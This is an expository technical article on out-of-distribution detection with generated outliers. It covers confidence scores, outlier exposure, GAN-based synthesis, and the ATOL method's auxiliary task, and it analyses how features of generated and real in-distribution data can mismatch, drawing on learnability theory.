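# Mismatch between generated and real in-distribution data in outlier-synthesis detectors

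## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with generated outliers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs belong to none of the classes a classifier has learned, and OOD detection is the task of identifying them. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same classes and the same source as the classifier's training set. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also assign one of those ten labels to a chest X-ray, often with high confidence. A detector flags such inputs so that a person or a more conservative rule can handle them.

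Detectors tend to improve when training includes examples of OOD inputs. Good examples are hard to collect, so outlier-synthesis detectors generate them. Such a detector can even learn from a practice task made entirely of generated data, where auxiliary ID data stands in for the familiar classes and auxiliary OOD data for the outliers. But the network may represent the auxiliary ID data quite differently from the real ID data, which is the labelled training set. Because of this ID feature mismatch, the network could become very good at the practice task but little better at the real one.

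### Confidence outside the known classes

For an input $x$, a classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_K$, the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

These probabilities sum to one over the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". That would do little harm if the classifier gave unfamiliar inputs an even spread, say 10% for each of ten classes, but nothing in ordinary training encourages this. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y(x)$ for a training input $x$ whose correct class is $y$. It falls as the probability of that class rises, but it applies only to training inputs, so the classifier extrapolates everywhere else.

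Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) explain in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* that the boundaries between classes divide up the whole input space, including the parts far outside the support of the ID data (the region in which the distribution places its samples). A point far from all the data still falls in some class's region, and it may lie further from the nearest boundary than any real member of that class. A classifier can therefore label unfamiliar inputs confidently. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) mention in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* that networks for reading handwritten digits often give 91% probability to a single digit when shown random noise. Du (2025), in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, shows an object detector for driving scenes confidently labelling a helicopter as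 one of its known objects.

### From a score to a detector

Turning a classifier into a detector requires a score $s(x)$ that tends to be higher for ID inputs, and a threshold $t$. The detector accepts $x$ as ID if $s(x) \ge t$ and flags it otherwise.

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, as a baseline score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It is lower on average for OOD inputs, though on its own it is a poor guide to how far to trust a prediction. MaxLogit, $\max_k z_k$, uses the largest logit without applying the softmax. Hendrycks and later co-authors recommended it for classifiers with many classes in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), because logits, unlike probabilities, need not sum to a fixed total. The third common score, from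 *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), is the negative energy, $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which uses all the logits.

The three are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

so the logarithm of the softmax confidence is MaxLogit minus the negative energy. If both are high for a familiar image and both are lower for an unfamiliar one, the subtraction throws most of the difference away. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* has a neat case of this: an ID image and a photograph of a house number get softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

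MaxLogit is still a standard baseline. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) call it the simplest and most powerful method, then improve on it by adding some of the other logits. But according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a softmax score with an adjustable temperature generally separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs better, because MaxLogit ignores every class but the top one.

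Papers in this field report FPR95 and AUROC for nearly every experiment. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance. Suppose one of twenty ID images scores 2 and the other nineteen score 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 24, while five OOD images score 1, 3, 4.5, 7.5 and 9.5. A threshold of 6 accepts nineteen of the ID images, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 40%. The number of ID images that score higher than each OOD image is 20, 19, 19, 17 and 15 respectively. These add up to 90 of the 100 possible pairs, so AUROC is 90%.

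If the ID image at 6 also drops to 2, the threshold must drop to 2. The detector then accepts four of the five OOD images as ID, and FPR95 doubles to 80%, while AUROC falls only to 88%. FPR95 is very sensitive to the few ID images with the lowest scores, so a training method that disrupts those scores can make FPR95 much worse while barely changing AUROC.

### Training on example outliers

No score helps much if the network gives ID and OOD inputs similar logits in the first place. Outlier exposure changes the network itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers to give near-uniform predictions on a set of example outliers. With $P_{\text{in}}$ for the ID distribution, $P_{\text{out}}$ for the distribution of the example outliers and $\mathcal{U}$ for the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes, the objective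 is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on ID data, and it keeps the classifier accurate. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from uniform:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k.$$

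It is zero when every class gets $1/K$. For ten classes, with 91% on one and 1% on each of the others, it is about 1.85. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the terms; Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, where the cost in accuracy was negligible. (They write the second term as a cross-entropy, which differs only by the constant $\log K$ and has the same gradients.)

It is worth working out what this objective asks for at a single point. Let $a$ be the density of ID data at $x$ and $b$ the density of example outliers there, and suppose the correct label $y$ is unambiguous. A sufficiently flexible network then minimises the loss at $x$ by predicting

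$$p_y(x) = \frac{a + \lambda b/K}{a + \lambda b}.$$

The optimal confidence is 1 where there are only ID data and $1/K$ where there are only outliers. Where there are neither, both densities are zero and the objective doesn't constrain the network, which extrapolates as before. So the example outliers need to lie where unfamiliar inputs will later appear, or at least close enough for the low confidence to spread to them.

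It does spread when the outliers come from a huge web-scraped image collection. Hendrycks and colleagues cut the error of the softmax score from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version. These figures are also labelled FPR95, but with the roles reversed. They give the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers, so they can't be compared directly with the other FPR95 figures below.

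### Why real outliers are hard to collect

OOD data are everything outside the known classes, which is far too much to sample. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem with the same kind of objective when they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier using photographs of house numbers as the outliers. The network learned to recognise house numbers, and the share of them that the detector rejected at 95% acceptance of ID data rose from 13.7% to 99.8%. On two sets of unfamiliar images that were absent from training, the share rejected fell from 13.6% to 9.9% and from 14.0% to 10.5%.

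A broad collection avoids that failure, but it will also contain the known classes. Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove the CIFAR images from their web collection, and the thousand ImageNet-1K classes from the larger ImageNet set that they used elsewhere. This gets harder as the number of known classes grows. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, applied outlier exposure to a classifier of the thousand ImageNet classes and got an FPR95 of 73.80%, hardly better than the 75.22% of the plain softmax score. They attributed this to overlap between the collected outliers and the ID classes. Sorting the images by hand would fix the overlap, but labelled OOD data are expensive, which Du gives as a reason for synthesising them.

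### Outliers as images and as feature vectors

Outlier synthesis needs only the ID data, which are always available. The synthetic outliers replace $P_{\text{out}}$ in the objective. They can be images or feature vectors, which enter the network at different points. A classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns an input into a vector called its embedding, and a final part that turns the embedding into logits. A synthetic image passes through both parts, while a synthetic feature vector skips the extractor and is treated as the embedding of an unfamiliar input.

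In *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, Tao, Du and colleagues (2023) generate outliers as embedding vectors, which they consider more tractable than generating images. They find training embeddings whose neighbours are unusually far away, sample random points around them and keep the points furthest from the data. One drawback is that people can't look at a synthetic vector and see what it is meant to represent.

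The image form is older and began with the question of where to place a limited number of outliers. Lee and colleagues placed two classes of points near the middle of a square 100 units wide. With 100 outliers scattered over the whole square, the classifier stayed overconfident in regions around the data. With 100 outliers in a central square 40 units wide, about six times as dense, it was confident only near the data and uncertain everywhere else in the large square. They concluded that outliers close to the in-distribution data help most, on the assumption that low confidence at the edge of that data spreads outwards.

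To get such outliers for images they adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator $G$, turning random vectors into images, with a discriminator $D$, estimating whether an image came from the training set. Their joint objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}\,\|\,p(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big],$$

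where $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images. The first two terms are outlier exposure with generated outliers. The last two are the standard GAN loss, which draws the generated images towards the training data. The divergence term also acts on the generator, and there it favours images on which the classifier is already unsure. The balance between the two pulls should leave the generated images at the thinly populated edge of the ID data.

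With this method, a CIFAR-10 classifier that accepted 95% of ID data rejected 39.1% of unfamiliar scene photographs, up from 14.0%. However, Lee and colleagues tuned their settings on 1,000 images from each OOD set. Hendrycks and colleagues reran Lee's code with default settings and one model for all test sets. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate rose from 32.3% to 37.3%, though AUROC improved slightly, from 88.1% to 89.6%. Fine-tuning the same network on real outliers reduced the false-alarm rate to 11.8%.

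Later methods mostly changed where the generated images should lie. Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's goal. Their ConfGAN generates images that lie away from the training data but that the classifier labels with confidence, and the classifier then learns to be unsure about them. Vernekar and colleagues objected that GAN samples fail to cover the whole edge of the ID data. They also reported, from an earlier analysis, that low confidence at the edge does not reliably extend to points far away. They therefore added a class for outliers and generated images for it with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and rebuilds them. They made some outliers by shifting training images slightly in a direction in which the data do not vary. They generated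 others from codes at a fixed distance from the centre of a class, chosen so that 95% of its training images lie closer in. One training image in twenty therefore lies further out than these outliers, which may be a problem. Two further methods are G2D, which takes images from an early stage of the generator's training, and CMG, which generates images from mixtures of classes.

Zheng and colleagues compared all five methods on common benchmarks. The table gives average FPR95 in per cent. It lists Lee and colleagues' method as BoundaryGAN and Vernekar and colleagues' as ManifoldGAN. The first two rows are ordinary classifiers trained without outliers.

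| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.03 | 78.44 | 75.22 |
| MaxLogit | 33.52 | 71.27 | 71.53 |
| BoundaryGAN | 55.60 | 76.72 | 85.48 |
| ConfGAN | 31.57 | 74.86 | 74.88 |
| ManifoldGAN | 26.68 | 73.54 | 72.50 |
| G2D | 31.83 | 70.73 | 74.93 |
| CMG | 39.83 | 79.60 | 72.95 |

Three of the five methods beat plain MaxLogit on CIFAR-10. Only G2D does on CIFAR-100, by half a point, and none does on ImageNet. The choice of score may explain part of this, but these are small improvements for the work of training a generator.

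### When the outliers show known classes

Zheng and colleagues blame mistaken OOD generation, their term for generated "outliers" that show one of the ID classes, such as a recognisable horse in the outlier set for a classifier with a horse class. The approach itself causes this, because a generator that has learned only from ID data is best at making ID-like images, and without real OOD data there is no independent way to check which of its images are safe to use as outliers.

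Early work already showed that generated outliers can resemble in-distribution (ID) data. Lee and colleagues remarked that their GAN, trained on handwritten digits, still produced some new digit-like images. Sricharan and Srivastava found that the same method, trained on handwritten letters, generated complete characters much like the real ones, while ConfGAN generated fragments. More recently, in the street-scene images of *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), generated outliers contain altered ID objects unless an extra step restores the affected regions. Outliers generated as feature vectors may also overlap with normal data when the embedding space separates normal from abnormal data poorly, according to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026).

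To measure the harm, Zheng and colleagues simulated it by mixing real ID images into a set of real outliers. They then used this set to train a WRN-40-2, a wide residual network with 40 layers, on CIFAR-100 with outlier exposure. FPR95 rose from 35.70% with a clean outlier set to 64.21% when ID images made up 75% of the set.

The formula for $p_y$ suggests an explanation. At 75% contamination, the outlier set puts three quarters of the ID density on ID inputs, so $b = 0.75a$. With $\lambda = 1$ and 100 classes, the best prediction for an ID image drops from full confidence to about 58%. For genuine outliers in the training set it stays at 1%, so an ideal network would still separate the two perfectly. But the network can remain highly confident on test inputs that resemble neither the ID data nor the training outliers. Accepting 95% of the ID images now requires a lower threshold, and more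 of these unfamiliar inputs are then accepted too.

The test is limited in two ways. First, the contaminating images were real photographs from the training classes, not generated images. A network might tell a generated horse from a photographed one by texture or small generator flaws, which would make the contradiction in its training milder than in the simulation. Second, 64.21% is still better than the 71.27% that MaxLogit reaches on CIFAR-100 without any outliers, and better than all five GAN methods. Even a badly contaminated set of real outliers therefore seems better than using none, and contamination is probably only part of why the GAN methods perform poorly. Low diversity may be another cause, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that outlier exposure depends heavily on the diversity of the outliers.

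### A practice task made of generated data

Most earlier methods try to pick better outliers. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any selection rule can be reliable without real OOD data, so their method, Auxiliary Task-based OOD Learning (ATOL), does not require the generated outliers to be truly OOD. It generates auxiliary ID data and auxiliary OOD data from two separate regions of the generator's input space. Alongside its ordinary training on real ID data, the network learns to classify the auxiliary ID data and to give near-uniform predictions on the auxiliary OOD data.

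In this practice task, an auxiliary OOD image may look like a horse, and an auxiliary ID image may look like nothing in particular. The task is still well posed as long as the two generated sets do not overlap. The real task also requires the auxiliary OOD data to lie outside the real ID data, at least in the network's embeddings. Zheng and colleagues argue that this follows if the network separates the two auxiliary sets and gives the auxiliary ID data nearly the same distribution of embeddings as the real ID data.

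## How auxiliary in-distribution data are made

ATOL needs two sets of generated images that do not overlap. Separating the images directly would be very hard, because even a small CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and nobody knows exactly which parts of that space a generator fills. Zheng and colleagues therefore separate the inputs to the generator $G$, which are short random vectors called latent codes, with far fewer dimensions than images. They pick two non-overlapping regions of latent codes, then train the generator so that the separation should carry over to the images.

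### Two regions of latent codes

The auxiliary ID codes come from a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made up of several bell-shaped clusters called components. There is one component for each of the $K$ classes, and the density of the mixture is

$$\mathcal{M}(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k,\, \sigma I),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_k, \sigma I)$ is a Gaussian density with centre $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma$ in every direction. Each coordinate of a centre is either $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, chosen at random, so the centres are corners of a hypercube. Zheng and colleagues do not fit the mixture to any data. The auxiliary OOD codes come from a uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}_Z$ over a box, and a threshold $\tau$ on the mixture density keeps the two kinds of code apart:

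$$\mathcal{Z}^{\text{ID}} = \{z \sim \mathcal{M} : \mathcal{M}(z) > \tau\}, \qquad \mathcal{Z}^{\text{OOD}} = \{z \sim \mathcal{U}_Z : \mathcal{M}(z) \le \tau\}.$$

The method draws codes from the mixture and discards those where the density is too low. It also draws codes from the box and discards those where the density is too high, and no code can pass both tests.

A two-dimensional case makes this concrete. Take two classes with centres at $(5,5)$ and $(-5,-5)$, $\sigma = 0.1$, a square running from $-8$ to $8$ in each direction, and a threshold at 1% of the peak density. At distance $r$ from a centre the density is $e^{-r^2/2\sigma}$ times its peak, and the other component is too far away to matter. The density is therefore above the threshold when

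$$r < \sqrt{2\sigma \ln 100} = \sqrt{0.2 \times 4.605} \approx 0.96.$$

The auxiliary ID region consists of two discs of radius 0.96. They contain 99% of the mixture's draws but cover only 2.3% of the square. The auxiliary OOD codes fill the rest of the square.

Zheng and colleagues give no value for $\tau$, so the 1% is only an illustration. A 1% threshold would not work in many dimensions, because almost all of a Gaussian's draws lie well away from its centre. When they tried several sizes with an untrained generator, 64 dimensions did best. At that size, a 1% threshold would discard all but about one in $10^{16}$ of the mixture's draws.

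For both CIFAR benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues report $\mu = 5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a box size of 8, with 64 real ID images, 64 auxiliary ID images and 256 auxiliary OOD images in each training step. But their published command for CIFAR-100 uses $\mu = 1.2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. In their CIFAR-100 tests, lowering $\mu$ from 5 to 1 reduced FPR95 from 62.54% to 55.24%, very close to the headline result of 55.22%.

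### An assigned label

Each auxiliary ID image takes the class label of the component that its code came from. If the third component is labelled "horse", every image from it counts as a horse, whatever it shows. The component's position is random, so there is no reason to expect its images to show horses, and they could look like trucks instead. They may also be unrecognisable smears of colour, because GAN generators usually train on codes from a standard normal distribution, in which a coordinate of 5 almost never occurs, and here every coordinate of every centre is 5 or $-5$.

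During training, the label "horse" therefore covers both photographs of horses and images generated from one small region of codes. The classifier has to learn to give both the same output, even if they have nothing visible in common.

An auxiliary class is probably also much less varied than a real one. With $\sigma = 0.1$ in 64 dimensions, two codes from the same component are typically about 3.6 units apart, while two from a box spanning $-8$ to $8$ are about 52 units apart. If the generator keeps distances in proportion, two auxiliary horses differ about a fifteenth as much as two auxiliary OOD images do. A network could do well at the practice task by remembering roughly one template per class, but this would work poorly on photographs, where horses vary in pose, colour and background.

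### One generator for both parts

The GAN methods that came before ATOL train on real ID images and generated outliers. The network can therefore learn to make confident predictions on anything that looks like a photograph and uncertain ones on anything with generator artifacts, such as odd textures or blurred edges. This rule would bring the outlier-exposure loss close to zero, but it would fail on real OOD inputs, which are mostly photographs too.

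ATOL blocks this shortcut by using one generator for both the auxiliary ID and auxiliary OOD images in the practice task. Both sets have the same kinds of flaw, so the network can't separate them by detecting whether an image is generated. To be confident about the ID images and unsure about the OOD images, it has to use whatever differences in content result from drawing their codes from different regions.

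The real ID images are still photographs, so the network can distinguish them from all the generated images. Even with a single generator, it could keep the photographs in one part of its embedding space and solve the practice task in another.

### Keeping distant codes distant as images

Disjoint codes don't guarantee disjoint images, because a generator can turn two different codes into the same picture. If a generator kept all distances in proportion, different codes would always give different images. To push $G$ towards this behaviour, Zheng and colleagues add a training term based on the correlation of distances. They cite *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning* (Zhen, Meng and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a related statistic as a general-purpose regulariser, an extra term that steers what a network learns.

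Let $d(z_1,z_2)$ be the straight-line distance between two codes minus the average distance over all pairs, and define $d(G(z_1),G(z_2))$ in the same way for their images. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{reg}} = -\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[d(z_1,z_2)\; d(G(z_1),G(z_2))\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[d(z_1,z_2)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[d(G(z_1),G(z_2))^2\big]}}.$$

This loss is the negative of the ordinary correlation coefficient between code distances and image distances, so lowering it raises the correlation. (The published formula omits the squares in the denominator, which would make it divide by zero because centred distances average to zero.) Each update draws a batch of codes from the uniform distribution and adjusts the generator to lower only this loss, so nothing at this stage trains it to produce realistic images. The generator then stays fixed while the classifier trains.

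A high correlation between code distances and image distances does not guarantee that different codes give different images. For example, three codes on a line at 0, 1 and 10 could have images at 0, 0 and 10. The code distances are then 1, 9 and 10, the image distances are 0, 10 and 10, and their correlation is 0.995, yet the codes at 0 and 1 give the same image. In the two-dimensional case above, a code at the centre of a disc is auxiliary ID and a code one unit away is auxiliary OOD, so a generator that gave both codes the same image would put that image in both sets.

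The choice of pairs is another weakness. Both codes in a pair come from the uniform distribution, and in 64 dimensions nearly all such pairs are between 40 and 64 units apart. The generator therefore almost never trains on two nearby codes, or on a code from inside a component. It must generalise from these distant pairs to separate the auxiliary ID images from their surroundings.

### Why the two parts must not overlap

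Zheng and colleagues state their requirement for the images themselves. With $\mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}$ and $\mathcal{G}^{\text{OOD}}$ for the distributions of auxiliary ID and auxiliary OOD images, it is

$$\operatorname{supp}\mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}} \cap \operatorname{supp}\mathcal{G}^{\text{OOD}} = \emptyset.$$

If an image could appear in both sets, the network would be trained to output both a confident label and a uniform prediction for it, which no network can do.

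The condition comes from a theory of when OOD detection is learnable at all. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) introduced the theory, and Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended it. The learner sees only ID data. It must produce a rule $h$ that gives each test input a known class or flags it as OOD, and an unknown share $\alpha$ of the test inputs are OOD. The risk of the rule is

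$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are its average losses on ID and OOD inputs. Detection is learnable over a family of ID and OOD distributions if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest achievable risk as the ID sample grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of distributions in the family and every $\alpha$.

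Overlap between ID and OOD inputs rules this out because the right way to treat a shared region depends on $\alpha$, the fraction of test inputs that are OOD. Suppose that 10% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs fall in a region where nothing distinguishes them. If $\alpha$ is 1%, accepting everything in the region causes errors on 0.5% of all inputs, and flagging everything causes errors on 9.9%. If $\alpha$ is 50%, accepting everything causes errors on 25%, and flagging everything causes errors on only 5%. The ID training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which choice is better.

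Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition for every $\alpha$:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h).$$

A rule that accepts every input and classifies the ID ones correctly has no ID risk, and a rule that flags every input as OOD has no OOD risk. If both rules are available, the right-hand side is zero. When the ID and OOD distributions overlap, no single rule can avoid both kinds of error, so the left-hand side is positive and the condition fails.

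But Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable over the family of all pairs with disjoint supports if the available rules have a finite VC dimension (a measure of how flexible a set of rules is) and meet two mild further conditions. For fully connected networks, detection is learnable over this family only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR images, so meeting it helps little in practice.

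These results seem too pessimistic, given that detectors often work. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask whether the definition of learnability is too strict. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to suffice for every pair of distributions in the family. They also consider non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm must eventually stop with an accurate rule but may need far more data for some pairs than for others.

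Disjoint supports are not enough to pass even this easier test. A sample spread evenly along an interval could come from ID data that fill the interval, with all the outliers elsewhere, or from ID data at a million scattered points, with outliers in the gaps between them. Both cases have disjoint supports, and a sample of a hundred would usually look the same in either. A detector should accept the gaps in the first case and reject them in the second, and the wrong choice causes large errors. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because there could be even more scattered points. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learning rule has an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every disjoint pair. This bound is 25% when half of the inputs are OOD.

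A gap of known width between the ID and OOD supports makes detection non-uniformly learnable, because the learner can accept every point within that distance of a training example and never accept an outlier. If the ID support also has a known maximum size, detection is uniformly learnable. Without such a gap, detection is still non-uniformly learnable if the supports are disjoint and either the ID or the OOD distribution has a density that changes gradually, at a rate with a known limit (Hölder continuity), because little of the data can then lie close to the boundary. Again, a limit on the size of the ID support makes the result uniform.

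The impossibility results concern learners that never see an outlier, so they apply to ATOL's real task but not to its practice task, which supplies both auxiliary ID and auxiliary OOD images. Telling these images apart is ordinary supervised classification, and the only reason for disjoint supports there is that contradictory examples cause unavoidable errors. Apart from tuning its settings on validation data, ATOL derives its detection rule from ID data alone, and generating images along the way adds no information about real outliers. If it works, this must be partly because real ID and OOD data are favourably arranged, for example with a gap between them.

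### Removing the threshold or the distance term

Zheng and colleagues tested both parts of the construction by removing them one at a time. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with the plain MaxLogit detector for comparison.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATOL | 14.54 | 55.06 |
| Without the distance term | 41.13 | 82.80 |
| Without the threshold | 87.64 | 92.90 |
| MaxLogit, no outliers | 33.52 | 71.27 |

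Both reduced versions perform worse than MaxLogit, so a badly constructed practice task is worse than none. They also perform worse than ATOL without its alignment loss.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the damage from removing the distance term to ambiguous images, which is plausible. The codes lie far outside the range on which such generators usually train, and an unregularised generator may well turn many of them into nearly the same picture. Auxiliary ID and OOD images would then be nearly identical even though their codes differ.

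The result without the threshold is much harder to understand. AUROC fell to 59.32% on CIFAR-10 and 51.34% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 50%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the two distributions of codes, but there should be hardly any. Even in the two-dimensional case, only 2.3% of the uniform codes land in the discs, where the mixture is far denser. The network should still be 99.8% confident at the centre of a disc and about 84% confident at its edge, according to the formula for optimal confidence under outlier exposure with $\lambda = 1$ and a generator that never merges two codes. Even the outlier set that was 75% real ID images reduced performance much less.

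In many dimensions the overlap practically vanishes. With ten components in 64 dimensions, each with a region large enough to hold 99% of its draws, and a box from $-8$ to $8$, the chance that a uniform code lands in any of these regions is below one in $10^{60}$. The published command for CIFAR-10 sets the centres at a mean of 5 and the box size to 4. If that means a box from $-4$ to $4$, or a narrower one, the box doesn't reach the components at all. The CIFAR-100 command puts the centres inside such a box, but in 64 dimensions the chance that a uniform code lands in any component's region is still below one in $10^{20}$.

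The threshold should therefore discard practically none of the uniform codes, so removing it should leave the auxiliary OOD images unchanged. It might discard the mixture codes furthest from their centres. But a typical mixture code is about 2.5 units from its centre, while a typical uniform code is about 54 units from that centre, so keeping those mixture codes would not make the two sets of codes overlap.

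The paper and the instructions published with the code contain no other explanation. Perhaps the version without a threshold differed in some other way, such as drawing both sets of codes from largely the same region. Most images in the practice task would then have had conflicting labels, which could explain a result near chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the threshold matters at the published settings. The test of the distance term is easier to interpret, and it suggests that separating the codes is not enough to separate the images.

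## Why generated and real in-distribution features differ

Even if the generator keeps auxiliary ID and auxiliary OOD images apart, the network may represent auxiliary ID images differently from real ID images for several reasons.

### A difference between two embedding distributions

Let $\phi$ be the feature extractor. If images come from a distribution $P$, their embeddings $\phi(x)$ have a distribution too, called the pushforward of $P$, with the symbol $\phi_\# P$. The ID feature mismatch is the difference between $\phi_\# P_{\text{in}}$, for real ID images, and $\phi_\# \mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}}$, for auxiliary ID images. Zheng and colleagues require that

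$$\phi_\# P_{\text{in}} \approx \phi_\# \mathcal{G}^{\text{ID}},$$

but they don't specify a distance or say how small it has to be, so the mismatch is a matter of degree.

The mismatch depends on the network as well as the images. If a feature extractor output only the average brightness of each image, the features of horse photographs and smears of colour with the same brightness distribution would match perfectly. Any two sets of images would also match if the extractor gave every image the same embedding, but that network would be useless. A small mismatch is therefore worth having only if the network still separates the classes from each other and the auxiliary ID images from the auxiliary OOD images.

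Two distributions can also have the same mean and still differ. If the embeddings of auxiliary horses cluster tightly in the middle of a much wider spread of real horses, their mean is right but their spread is too small. Two datasets could also match as wholes while their classes differ, for example if the auxiliary horses lie among the real trucks and the auxiliary trucks among the real horses. Training with labels on both sets makes such a swap unlikely, because the same embedding would then need two different labels.

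### Related problems

Mistaken OOD generation, in which generated outliers show known classes, is a separate problem from the mismatch between generated and real ID features. The GAN methods before ATOL have no auxiliary ID data and so no such mismatch, but their outliers can still show a known class such as horses. A generator could also make outliers that show no known class while its auxiliary ID images are embedded far from any real photograph.

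A detector can also fail because the outliers in training differ from those it is later used on. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) measure this gap in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance samples from one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. Under certain assumptions, they prove an upper limit on the combined loss on ID data and unseen outliers. The limit is the lowest achievable loss on ID data and training outliers, plus a term proportional to this distance and terms that shrink as the sample sizes grow. Detection can therefore be poor when the distance is large, but it need not be. The classifier that Lee and colleagues trained to reject house numbers had this problem, since it got no better at rejecting other outliers. It had no ID feature mismatch, because all its ID data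 were real.

Ordinary shift at test time is a difference between the real ID data a classifier is trained on and the real ID data it receives in use. For example, a classifier may learn from daytime photographs of horses and then receive night-time ones. This can happen without a generator, and matching the auxiliary ID data perfectly to the training photographs would not prevent it.

### Labels without shared meaning

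ATOL's auxiliary images for the class "horse" need not look like horses, so learning the features that identify photographed horses, such as legs or a mane, does not lead a network to embed the two groups close together. Zheng and colleagues write that real and auxiliary data have "completely different high-level semantics".

They also tried meaningless labels, drawing all auxiliary ID codes from a single Gaussian centred on zero and giving each image a random label. FPR95 rose from 14.62% to 21.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.52% to 61.54% on CIFAR-100.

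In this version, every auxiliary ID image is equally likely to get any label, so a uniform prediction gives the lowest expected cross-entropy. A uniform prediction is also the target for auxiliary OOD images, so the labels no longer teach the network to tell the two sets apart. This version still keeps about 62% of ATOL's improvement over plain MaxLogit on both benchmarks. Much of the improvement may therefore come from uniform predictions on generated images in general, or from the extra fine-tuning, rather than from learning the practice task.

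Labels that fit the content would remove this cause of mismatch. Text-to-image models can supply them, because the prompt "horse" usually produces a recognisable horse, although it can still differ from the horses in the training set.

### Missing variety

A generator may leave out whole classes or the less common views within a class. A GAN also can't exactly reproduce nearly all real images. If its codes have 64 dimensions, its outputs fill at most a 64-dimensional surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR images, and a photograph will almost never lie exactly on that surface.

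Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that if real data lie where the generator places no samples, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated data and wrong on almost all real data. This can happen even if the Wasserstein distance between the two is tiny. The loss on generated data can't rule it out, because it isn't computed at the real points where the classifier fails.

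They also demonstrated such a classifier on ImageNet photographs and 32,200 generated counterparts from four current generators. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones. To produce such different error rates, it must distinguish the two kinds of image almost perfectly. Ordinarily trained networks did not behave this way, and those that made fewer errors on generated images tended to make fewer on real images too.

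The guarantee holds again if neither the classifier's output nor the true class probabilities can change too quickly between nearby inputs. It then depends on how often a real input lies too far from all the generated ones, and so in practice on how well the generated data cover the real data.

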